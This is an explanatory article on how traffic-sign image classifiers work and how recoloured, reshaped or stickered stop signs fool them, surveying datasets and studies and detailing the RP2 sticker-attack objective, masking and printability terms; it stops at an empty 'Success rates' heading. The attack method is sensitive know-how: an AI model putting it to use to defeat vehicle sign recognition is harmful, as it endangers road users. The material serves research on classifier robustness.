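# Altered Stop Signs and Image Classifiers: How Colour, Shape and Stickers Change What a Model Sees

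## How an image classifier reads a stop sign

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Carmakers and researchers use classifiers for traffic-sign recognition, in which a vehicle uses a camera to find and identify road signs. The best classifiers make fewer mistakes than people do on ordinary photographs of signs. But they can mislabel a stop sign that someone has recoloured, reshaped or put a few stickers on, although any driver would still recognise it. Whether a change causes a mistake depends on how the classifier turns a picture into a label and on the pictures used to train it.

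### The sign

A stop sign conveys its meaning through its red colour, its eight-sided outline and the word on its face. American highway officials chose the octagon in 1922, partly because many drivers had trouble reading and partly because drivers can recognise the shape from behind. American stop signs had a yellow background until 1954, at first because no available red resisted fading. Today's standard American sign is 30 inches across with letters 10 inches tall, so the word takes up a third of the sign's height.

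Most European signs follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which uses circles for prohibitions, triangles for warnings and an octagon for a full stop (Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund, 2012, *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems*). American signs mostly look nothing like their European counterparts, but the stop sign is the same in both systems (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015, *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*). Stop signs are red nearly everywhere, but their wording and shape vary. The word is ARRÊT in Quebec, ALTO in Mexico, PARE in Brazil and DUR in Turkey. Israel's sign shows a raised hand instead of a word, and Japan's has its word on an inverted red triangle.

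A stop sign's colour, shape and word all mean "stop", so a human driver can still recognise the sign by its outline if snow covers the word or sun bleaches the paint. A classifier won't necessarily be able to do this.

### From camera frame to label

Recognition has two main stages. A detector searches the whole scene and draws boxes around the signs, and in many systems it labels them too. A classifier gives one label to an image already cropped to the sign. A working system usually also tracks each sign over time. The simplest method, according to Møgelmose and colleagues, is to accept a candidate only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. Many laboratory studies skip detection and tracking and give the classifier images that are already cropped.

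The camera behind GTSRB, a German collection of labelled sign images, recorded frames of 1360 × 1024 pixels. A sign fills perhaps 15 × 15 of those pixels when distant and more than 200 in each direction when near. The network accepts only one input size, so the program resizes each cropped sign to fit. Attack studies on GTSRB have often used 32 × 32 pixels, while *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 224 × 224. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a 32 × 32 crop, the classifier's only input is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. At that size, the word STOP is at most about ten pixels tall.

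A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of classifier in these studies, processes the numbers in layers. In a convolutional layer a small window of weights, called a filter, slides across the grid and computes one output at each position (i, j):

f(i, j) = σ( Σ W(m, n) · g(i + m, j + n) + b )

Here g is the previous layer's output, W holds the filter's weights, b is a constant, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The sum runs over all positions in the window and all maps of the previous layer (in the first layer, the three colours). A filter in the first layer might give a high output wherever red meets white along a slanted edge. Pooling layers then shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and later filters combine the remaining values into larger patterns.

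Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, the 2012 paper on the GTSRB competition, print the full layout of a network from the winning team, of the Swiss institute IDSIA:

| Layer | Output | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 colour maps of 48 × 48 | |
| Convolution | 100 maps of 42 × 42 | 7 × 7 |
| Pooling | 100 maps of 21 × 21 | 2 × 2 |
| Convolution | 150 maps of 18 × 18 | 4 × 4 |
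| Pooling | 150 maps of 9 × 9 | 2 × 2 |
| Convolution | 250 maps of 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 |
| Pooling | 250 maps of 3 × 3 | 2 × 2 |
| Fully connected | 300 numbers | |
| Fully connected | 43 class scores | |

The 43 scores correspond to the 43 kinds of sign in GTSRB. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities, p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Unless the designers add a class or a threshold for doubtful cases, the network assigns one of these 43 labels to every image, so it labels any stop sign it fails to recognise as another kind of sign.

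### Training

The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them on labelled examples. For each image with true label y, the program computes a loss, usually L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the true label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99 percent and about 4.6 when it is 1 percent. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a little, and repeats. The IDSIA team went through the training images about 25 times per network, shifting, rotating and rescaling every image afresh on each pass.

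Any pattern that separates stop signs from the other classes in the training images will lower the loss, which has no specific term for octagons or letters. If redness and a white smudge in the middle are enough to separate them, learning the outline as well would lower the loss very little, so the classifier may not learn it.

### LISA and GTSRB

Two image collections supply the training data for most of the classifiers in this field. For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of daytime video while driving around Germany in March, October and November 2010. They started with 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs, then dropped the rare classes and kept 30 images from each pass of a sign, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. Later studies count one image fewer. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying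 Traffic and Road Signs* (2023), for example, gives 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. At 30 images per sign, the training set shows only about 1,300 physical signs.

The American collection, LISA, is named after the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles in San Diego. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page lists 47 sign types and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. The signs range from 6 × 6 to 167 × 168 pixels, some in colour and some in greyscale. The footage comes from several vehicles in Southern California, and Møgelmose and colleagues, who made the dataset, advise anyone interested in bad weather to use a different one.

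GTSRB and LISA both contain far more images of some signs than of others. Speed limits make up a third of GTSRB. In LISA, *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) counts 1,821 stop signs against 2 images of the 55 mph limit, so a program that always answered "stop" would be right for nearly a quarter of the images. To reduce the imbalance, many researchers keep only LISA's 16 most frequent signs, as *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) notes. *DARTS* instead brought every GTSRB class up to 2,000 training images by mirroring images and changing their perspective. This adds new viewing angles but no new colours. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) introduced a replacement for LISA that covers the United States and Canada, with 1,000 training images in each of 40 classes.

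### What test accuracy measures

Test accuracy is the share of held-out images that a model labels correctly. In the GTSRB competition, IDSIA's committee, a group of networks that decide jointly, reached 99.46 percent, compared with 99.22 percent for the best human participant and 98.84 percent for the average one. The public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum lists a later network at 99.71 percent.

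The test images come from the same camera, roads and months as the training images. The GTSRB team kept all pictures of one physical sign on the same side of the split, since otherwise a network could score well by recognising a particular post and its background. The original LISA release has no dedicated test set, so a study that splits it at random, image by image, can put neighbouring frames of one sign on both sides. Experimenters also tend to keep the class proportions the same in both sets, as *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) did with LISA. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the test set then lacks whatever was missing from the training set.

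In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a model trained on GTSRB scored 99.9 percent on GTSRB's own test images, but 89.4 and 87.4 percent on two computer-rendered versions of the same German signs and 77.1 percent on another synthetic set. Some of that drop may come from the artificial look of the pictures. But training on synthetic signs and testing on the real ones lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so the narrowness of GTSRB probably explains part of the drop. Zhao and colleagues, who assembled over a million sign images from around the world, also warn that models often do much worse in a new region, even on signs that are nominally identical.

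The committee was 99.46 percent accurate, but more than 15 percent of its errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. Nobody had tampered with the sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the networks misread the frames in which overexposure had washed out its yellow centre. People recognise this sign easily because no other has its shape, but the outline was not enough for the networks once the colour was lost.

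### Adversarial examples and blind spots

A perturbation is any change to the sign or its image, whether computed or natural. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs while a person still sees the true object. In symbols, let x be the image, y its true label and f(x) the label the classifier returns. The altered image is

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

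where δ is the perturbation and ε a limit on its size. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, f(x') ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only with one chosen wrong label, f(x') = y*, for example a speed limit.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size, and the choice of norm determines which changes count as small. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 means that no colour value moves by more than 3 percent of its range, which a person will hardly notice. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all changes. The L0 "norm" (not strictly one) counts how many values changed. A sticker is small by L0 but huge by L∞, because it changes a few values by a lot. Painting the whole sign blue is a large change by all three measures, yet a person can still read the word. Studies of physical signs therefore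 often drop the formal limit and require only that a human would still name the sign correctly, which is a looser condition and leaves more room for argument.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can compute which change to each pixel raises the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes one black-box method, in which the attacker queries the target model, trains a substitute on its outputs, attacks the substitute and tries the result on the target. This relies on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made on one model also works against a different model. The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which the altered input has the intended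 effect. A trial may be one image, one video frame or one whole drive past the sign, so rates from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

The term "blind spot" goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) searched systematically for tiny changes that would flip a network's label, and reliably found them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists among their main results that on some datasets a person could not tell the altered picture from the original, and that the same altered picture often fooled networks with other architectures or other training images. Szegedy's team concluded that such networks have "intrinsic blind spots", whose structure is connected to the distribution of the data in a non-obvious way. *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks* (2018) later used the term for failures of convolutional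 networks on altered images. In current use, a blind spot is a kind of input, such as the washed-out diamond, on which a model fails although its average test accuracy is high. The failure need not involve an attacker.

### Choices about data and choices about the model

The 2013 formulation traced the problem to both the network and the data, and the people who build a classifier make decisions about both. Data-centric choices concern the images, classes, labels and augmentations (artificially varied copies) in the training set. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017), for instance, removed every GTSRB image smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, which excluded stop signs as they appear from far away, when a car has the most time to react.

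In the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) competition, Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun's team built a network that took greyscale images, while IDSIA kept all three colour channels. Sermanet and LeCun's network still reached 98.31 percent accuracy. A change in a stop sign's hue could not affect it if the brightness pattern stayed the same, but the network also could not use the sign's red colour to recognise it.

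### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested altered signs using several methods, which are suited to different questions. Pavlitska and colleagues found that the literature in 2023 still focused far more on attacks on classifiers than on attacks on detectors.

- Digital tests change one property of an image file, such as the colour or the outline, and hold the rest constant. They can show which of the sign's cues a given model depends on.
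- Tests with printed stickers, posters, shadows, projected light or snow put the change on a real sign, or imitate one. Where a camera films the actual sign, they show whether an error survives distance, viewing angle and daylight; the best-known is the 2018 experiment in which a few black and white stickers turned "stop" into "speed limit 45".
- Detector tests ask whether the trick still works when the model has to find the sign in a full scene first.
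- Trials on production cars, together with records from the road, are the only direct evidence on whether a vehicle that people can buy makes the same mistake.
- Theory tries to explain why such small changes are enough.
- Training experiments vary the data or the model and keep everything else fixed, which is how one finds out what caused a blind spot and whether a different choice would have removed it.

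## Digital tests that change only the colour or only the shape

If a network labels a stop sign correctly but mislabels it after an experimenter changes the red to blue in the image file, the network was depending on the red. Such tests are easy to run, and anyone with the images and the model can repeat them. They don't measure how often blue stop signs appear at real junctions. They also don't show why the network came to depend on the red, which could be because of the training images, the architecture or the training method.

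Changing only one property is harder than it sounds, because the same three numbers per pixel hold both the colour and the brightness. Suppose a camera records a stop sign's red as (180, 30, 40) and a blue paint as (30, 70, 160), for red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual conversion to greyscale weights the three channels roughly by how bright each looks to people:

grey = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

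In greyscale, the red is about 76 and the blue about 68, a difference of 3 percent of the scale. White letters at 255 stand out about equally from both. A greyscale network such as Sermanet and LeCun's would therefore receive almost the same image from a red stop sign as from a blue one, while a colour network would receive an image whose red channel had dropped from 180 to 30. But a lighter or darker blue would also change the greyscale image, so the test would no longer be about colour alone.

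### Negative images

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, recoloured images drastically by turning them into photographic negatives. Each channel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − x. The red above turns pale turquoise, (75, 225, 215), and the white letters turn black, but every edge stays in place.

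They trained convolutional networks on ordinary images and tested them on both ordinary and negative ones. Ten people also sorted GTSRB images into classes, with a sample picture of each class for reference. The participants did not know that some images would be negatives. For comparison, the experiment also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

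| Images | Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, colour | Eight-layer network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| GTSRB, colour | Ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| GTSRB, greyscale | Eight-layer network | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| GTSRB, greyscale | Ten people | 98.00% | 96.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Eight-layer network | 83.17% | 46.16% |
| MNIST | Five-layer network | 99.21% | 34.65% |

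Random guessing would score 3.76 percent on GTSRB, so the two sign networks were not far above chance. People's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that people who notice that the colours are useless turn to whatever feature still distinguishes a class, which is easy for a stop sign because it is the only octagonal sign in the collection. The figures are averages over all 43 classes, so accuracy on stop signs alone may have been higher or lower.

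The greyscale network's accuracy fell as much as the colour network's, although it had never received any hue information, so swapping light and dark was enough to cause the drop. In greyscale, the swap changes a stop sign's face from 76 to 179 and its letters from 255 to 0, which makes it a light sign with dark marks. A speed-limit sign looks roughly like that at 32 × 32 pixels. The experiment therefore tests contrast at least as much as colour.

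The network with the same architecture kept more than half of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the training images. Birds come in many colours, so a network has to learn to ignore colour to some extent, while the images within each GTSRB class look much alike. (CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, which makes a lucky guess more likely.) Adding more training images did not help by itself. After shifted and mirrored digits were added to MNIST, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99 percent, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65 to 12.38 percent. The extra copies varied the position of the digits but not their brightness.

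### Shifted hues

A year later, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, tried to change the colour and keep the brightness. They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from 0 at red through green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the three channel numbers. They then shifted the hue and saturation of the whole image by fixed amounts:

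H' = (H + δH) mod 1

S' = S + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

V' = V

For each image, a program tried random shifts in hue and saturation until the network mislabelled the image or the program reached 1,000 attempts. Hue could shift by any amount from the first attempt, but the saturation range started at zero and widened with each attempt so that the program would find natural-looking images first.

VGG16, a standard network, scored 93.6 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 5.7 percent after the search. The second figure is a worst case, because an image counts as a failure if any of its 1,000 recolourings fools the network. A single random change of hue fooled it on a little over 14 percent of images. The difference matters for road signs because a vandal who can query the model can search for a paint colour that fools it, whereas weather changes a sign's colour regardless of the model's output.

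Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images that were perturbed during training to cause the largest error. Its accuracy was 87.3 percent on ordinary images and 8.4 percent on recoloured ones. Its training had covered small changes to each pixel, whereas a shift from red to green is a very large change. A VGG16 network trained on randomly recoloured copies scored 69.1 percent on recoloured images, though this training lowered its accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, to 89.9 percent. They warned that this network might still fail on other kinds of change.

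Their method does not quite keep brightness constant. Moving the example red a third of the way round the wheel gives a green, (40, 180, 30), and two thirds gives a blue, (30, 40, 180). All three colours have a value of 180, but the greyscale formula gives 76 for the red, 121 for the green and 53 for the blue. Altered contrast could therefore have caused some of the errors, as with the negatives.

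The condition that people can still recognise the object also needs checking. Hosseini and Poovendran based this condition on the shape bias, a psychological finding that people name unfamiliar things more by their shape than by other properties. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such claims on human participants, recreated the attack with settings meant for ResNet-50, a common photograph classifier, and screened participants for colour-blindness.

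None of the CIFAR-10 images showed a road sign. A sign classifier might well do worse under the same search, because stop signs vary much less in colour than cars or birds do. The gap between the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results on negative images also suggests this.

### Faded colours

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) imitated the way sunlight gradually fades a sign by using visual-effects software to remove colour from Belgian street video in five steps. They also simulated eleven other conditions, such as blur, rain and dirt on the lens, at five levels each. The collection has 14 types of sign, including stop signs. They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 unaltered images and tested them on 3,334 images for each condition and level.

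At the most severe level of colour loss, accuracy fell by at least 10 percent for the classifiers that used colour pixels and for those that used histograms of edge directions. Classifiers that used greyscale pixels stayed about as accurate as before. Other damage had a much larger effect. Severe blur or overexposure lowered accuracy by at least 27 percent for every classifier, and severe video-compression errors, which displace parts of the picture, lowered it by at least 46 percent. Colour was therefore a useful cue for these classifiers but not the main one. Temel and colleagues concluded that losing or displacing the sign's structure did more harm than the other changes.

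Leaving colour out from the start, however, can reduce accuracy. In a follow-up on the same images, *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that the greyscale classifiers were less accurate than all the others on the first four levels of fading. To avoid this, they used filters that a network had learned from ordinary colour photographs without labels. Some filters responded to patches of colour and others to edges, and the researchers separated the two kinds using a statistical measure of how concentrated each filter's weights were. They then switched off the colour filters and trained a sign classifier on the edge filters alone. Its accuracy stayed high and nearly level as the colour faded, while every other classifier that took colour images became less accurate.

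These models were small even by 2018 standards, and the scores are averages over 14 sign types. But the results separate the effects of colour and brightness, which the negatives changed together. Removing colour while preserving light and dark reduced accuracy moderately, whereas reversing light and dark made the models fail almost completely.

### Brightness

Robey's doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), tested the effect of brightness using real photographs. Robey trained networks on naturally dark images from the ten largest GTSRB classes and tested them on naturally bright ones. A network with standard training scored 65.0 percent on the bright images in the thesis's results table, although the text gives "around 50%". Adversarial training against small pixel changes raised the score only to 67.6 percent. Training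 on brightened copies generated by a separate network raised it to between 74.8 and 82.0 percent, depending on how the program chose the copies. The same experiment with contrast instead of brightness gave 67.0 percent for standard training and up to 78.8 percent with generated copies.

These photographs are unedited, so the errors can't come from the artificial look of an edited image. But the two groups may differ in more than brightness. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), where the experiment first appeared, describes the thresholds between dark and bright as somewhat subjective. The thesis treats the dark images as night-time pictures, but the GTSRB team drove only by day, so these images more likely show signs in shade or against the light. Such signs may also have faced other directions or stood on other roads. A network trained on only the dark images also has fewer examples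 to learn from, which probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

Preprocessing can make a large difference here. In the CURE-TSR tests, the severest darkening cost the classifiers a few percent at most. Temel and colleagues credit a normalisation step, which included dividing each image x by its overall size ‖x‖. If every pixel darkens by the same factor c, the factor cancels:

(c·x) / ‖c·x‖ = x / ‖x‖

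Robey's standard network, trained on daylight images from CURE-TSR, scored 47.6 percent on the darkened ones. The two experiments used different networks and different selections of images, so normalisation may not be the whole explanation. Still, one line of preprocessing code can remove a weakness before training begins.

The cancellation works only when the whole sign darkens evenly. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) found that two GTSRB networks were robust to even changes in brightness but much less robust when some parts of the sign grew brighter and others darker. Real light often falls unevenly on a sign.

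Berghoff and colleagues also provide the best evidence that sensitivity to colour is avoidable. Their networks scored 99.0 and 97.4 percent on ordinary GTSRB images. During training, the researchers randomly cropped each image, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and slightly changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They also removed all colour from one image in ten. In the tests, they counted an image as robust only if the network correctly labelled every variant they tried. By this measure, both networks scored at least 93.9 percent for changes of hue, uniform changes of brightness and rotation. But the training had included these same kinds of change, and its colour changes were mild (a factor of up to 0.1). The results suggest that the networks could cope with a tinted or slightly faded stop sign, but they are probably weak evidence of how the networks would label a blue one.

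### Rotation, distance and viewing angle

Geometric changes move an image's pixels without altering its colours. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues reported the most thorough early test, on general photographs, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as misclassified if any combination produced a wrong label. Accuracy dropped from 93 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

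As with the hue search, this is a worst case. The networks did reasonably well on random rotations and shifts, though even those could lower accuracy by up to 30 percent. On ImageNet, adding randomly rotated and shifted copies to the training images barely improved worst-case accuracy, which reached 34 percent. The best result, 56 percent, came from combining two measures. During training, the program tried ten random variants of each image and used the hardest. In use, the network labelled several slightly moved copies of each picture and used the most frequent label.

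When Engstrom and colleagues rotated a square picture, they filled the empty corners with black, so the image changed in more than its angle. Their attacks also succeeded with a wider black border and with mirrored edges, so the black corners alone can't be responsible for the errors.

The results for signs are much better. Berghoff and colleagues report robustness scores of at least 93.9 percent for rotation, 94.7 percent for shifts, 93.0 percent for changes of scale, and 85.5 percent for shifts and changes of scale together. Sign crops are simpler than photographs of dogs or ships because the sign always fills most of the picture, and training had included modest rotations. The drop to 85.5 percent suggests that testing one property at a time overestimates how well a network performs on the road, where a sign can be small, off-centre and tilted all at once.

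Rotating a stop sign in the plane of the image mostly tests how a classifier responds to the word. A regular octagon looks the same after every turn of 45 degrees, so its outline is never more than 22.5 degrees from matching the upright one, but the letters lack this symmetry. Rotation can change the outline of the diamond-shaped right-of-way sign from the GTSRB competition more, because a turn of 45 degrees makes it an upright square.

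Distance and viewing angle matter more in practice, and simple geometry gives their size. In a basic camera model,

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

A standard American stop sign is 0.76 metres wide. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it spans about 25 pixels at 30 metres and 76 pixels at 10 metres. The letters are a third of the sign's height, so they grow from about 8 pixels to 25. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those 20 metres in about a second and a half. The 2017 study dropped all GTSRB images smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, which with this camera would exclude every stop sign more than 24 metres away.

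Turning the sign away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its apparent width by cos θ, which is one half at 60 degrees. At that angle and a distance of 30 metres, the sign is about 13 pixels wide and 25 high, and each of the four letters is about three pixels wide. The outline is no longer a regular octagon. If the program stretches the crop to a square before passing it to the network, this roughly restores the octagon's proportions but not the lost detail in the word. A network that had learned to rely on the letters would lose its main cue at this angle, while one that relied on redness would be barely affected, though colour is not the safer cue in every situation.

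### Removing one feature of a stop sign

All the tests so far used existing pictures, most of them altered. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated new pictures of stop signs with one feature missing and compared a model's answers with people's. Their method, DiffSign, is meant for appearing attacks, in which a model reports a sign where people see something else. Printed DiffSign images of other signs have also fooled two production cars.

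DiffSign starts with a text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written description. The description of a stop sign covers its shape, colour, text and pattern, and the attacker removes or replaces some of these, for example by asking for a painted ghost instead of the word "stop". DiffSign then runs the picture through a detector, YOLO v5, and keeps adjusting the inputs to the drawing process until the detector identifies a stop sign with enough confidence.

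Ma and colleagues removed each of the four features in turn, then all four together. They generated three attack images per condition and checked by eye that the intended feature was gone and the others were intact. They pasted the images into background scenes at random sizes and angles and recorded how often the model detected a stop sign. They also asked 100 people whether they recognised a stop sign.

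| Feature removed | Model reports a stop sign | People recognise a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

People needed the word most. Without it, 19 percent recognised a stop sign, hardly more than the 16 percent when all four features were missing. The word also mattered in a separate survey of 121 people in the same paper. In that survey, 90 percent recognised an ordinary stop sign. When shown images from an earlier attack method, 68 percent recognised a stop sign if the images contained the word STOP, and 26 percent if they did not.

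The model reported a stop sign most often without the word and least often without the octagon. Removing the colour gave the second-lowest rate for any single feature. Ma and colleagues describe this the wrong way round in their text, where they write that removing shape and colour significantly increases the rate. The table also has no row for a complete sign, so it has no baseline for measuring an increase. The researchers' conclusion that the model depends more on shape and colour than on text does fit the numbers, because removing a feature that matters should make the model less likely to report a stop sign.

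Each condition had only three images, so one unusually good or bad image could move a rate by several points, and the gap between colour (69 percent) and pattern (71 percent) is too small to mean anything. The larger problem is that the program had optimised every image to make a detector report a stop sign. In a separate test of the method, Ma and colleagues left out the part of the optimisation that rewards a detection, and the success rate for stop signs fell from 82.2 to 0.9 percent. The optimisation also explains how the model could report a stop sign in 54 percent of images that had none of the four features. The table therefore measures how well an optimiser can make up for a missing feature, not how often the model would recognise a plain red octagon with a blank face that had not been optimised to fool it.

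The ranking may also apply only to this detector. It was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the stop sign is the only labelled type of road sign. A detector can find nearly all of those signs by detecting red octagons, and recognising the word as well would help very little. A network that had to distinguish stop signs from 42 other types of sign might depend on different features.

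## Stickers and posters computed to change the label

In the best-known experiment with altered stop signs, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions. The networks they tested had to tell many types of sign apart. One labelled the clean sign correctly from every position, but labelled the altered sign "speed limit 45" all 15 times. The paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2018. Many of its raw counts come from an earlier version by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*.

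At the time it was unclear whether adversarial examples could work outside a computer. One group had computed an invisible change to a picture of a road sign, printed the result on A4 paper and concluded that such attacks fail in the physical world. Others had fooled networks with printed pictures and patterned spectacle frames, but in fairly steady conditions. Road signs are harder to attack because the camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't control the background, and printers can't reproduce every colour. A change too faint for people to see may also be too faint for the camera to record. Eykholt and colleagues therefore aimed for changes that people would notice but mistake for graffiti or fading.

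### The objective

The team's method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), reverses ordinary training. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the colours on part of the sign until the network gives a wrong label y* that the attacker has chosen. The program looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + (1/k) Σ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*)

In the last term, J is a loss like the one used in training, for example −log p(y*), but computed for the target label instead of the true one. The images x₁ to xₖ all show the same type of sign under different conditions. For the poster attack, the team took 34 photographs at various distances, angles and light levels. They also varied images artificially by cropping them at random, changing their brightness and distorting their geometry, but these changes can miss physical effects that real photographs capture.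 The function Tᵢ moves and tilts the perturbation to match the sign in photograph i, so that a single design has to work in all of them. The 2018 version of the paper writes this term as an expectation, which is the average over every viewing condition that could occur, and the photographs are a sample of those conditions.

Because the program averages the loss over all the photographs, it generally selects stickers that make the target label moderately probable from every position over stickers that work very well from some positions but fail from others. Suppose one design gives the target label a probability of 99 percent in half of the photographs and 1 percent in the other half, while another gives it 60 percent in all of them. With the logarithmic loss, the averages are 2.3 and 0.5, so the program keeps the second design, which has the lower loss.

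The first term, λ‖M·δ‖, penalizes the size of the perturbation δ. M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the network's input. Multiplying δ by M removes the perturbation wherever the mask is zero, including the whole background. λ sets how heavily size counts, so a higher λ produces a fainter change. For a poster, the mask covers the entire octagon, and the program can spread slight changes across it so that the sign merely looks faded. The changes have to be strong for stickers because the mask covers only a few small areas.

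NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues borrowed from the earlier work on spectacle frames:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p′|

The sum runs over the colours p̂ in the perturbation, and the product runs over the colours p′ that the printer can produce. If a colour is printable, one of the differences is zero, which makes the product zero. For a printer with only two shades, 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation value of 0.9 would score 0, while a mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Without this term, the program could produce a design that works in the image file but prints in the wrong colours.

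### Finding the sensitive regions

The team noticed that the position of the mask affected the success rate, so they used the program to find good positions. In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign and the size penalty used the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. In the second, the mask covered only the areas where the first pass had concentrated its changes, and the penalty used the L2 norm.

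The L1 penalty is 1.0 both for changing ten values by 0.1 each and for changing one value by 1.0. The L2 penalty is 0.32 for the first change and 1.0 for the second, so it favours spreading a change over many values. Because L1 does not, the program changes the pixels that lower the loss most for the size of the change, and leaves most of the other pixels alone.

On the network trained with American signs, the first pass produced several small patches. Eykholt and colleagues covered these with rectangles, which the second pass filled with solid black and white. They call the result "camouflage art". The octagon and the word were still plain to see, but strong contrast in a few places outweighed them. A driver would hardly use those places to recognise the sign, but the training had not required the network to treat the outline or the word as decisive.

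The program searched for the smallest change that would raise the score for "speed limit 45", so the patches do not necessarily show which parts of a clean stop sign the network uses to recognise it. A black rectangle could raise that score by covering part of the stop sign, or by adding something that resembles part of a speed-limit sign. Another target label might have produced patches elsewhere.

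The main evidence that position matters is a comparison with a second set of stickers, which spelled LOVE and HATE. The program chose their colours too, but the words determined where the stickers went, and these stickers fooled the network less often. Evtimov and colleagues think the letters missed the sensitive regions, which is plausible, but the letters also differed from the rectangles in shape and area. The researchers also adjusted the physical stickers by hand during the experiments and credit these adjustments with part of their success.

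### The two classifiers

The team found no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained their own, LISA-CNN. They used 4,083 images of the 17 most common of the 47 sign types in LISA, with at most 500 images per type. Stop signs reached that cap, while the 45 mph limit had 114 images and the right-turn warning had 70, the fewest. The choice and imbalance of classes may have made some mistakes easier to cause, but only experiments that vary the training data could show this. The network takes images of 32 × 32 pixels and has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It labelled 91 percent of its test images correctly, which is poor for a sign classifier and well below what people scored in the GTSRB competition, which used different signs.

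The second network, GTSRB-CNN, was larger, with seven convolutional layers and a published design known to work well on signs. It scored 95.7 percent. The researchers had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced all the German stop signs in GTSRB with American ones from LISA. They also took 181 photographs of American stop signs, and the network labelled all but one correctly (99.4 percent).

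Several American cameras had recorded the replacement stop signs, while a single German camera had recorded the other 42 classes. A network could therefore partly separate stop signs from the rest by the look of the footage rather than the design of the sign. The network's near-perfect score on the team's own photographs suggests that it did not rely on the footage alone.

### Success rates

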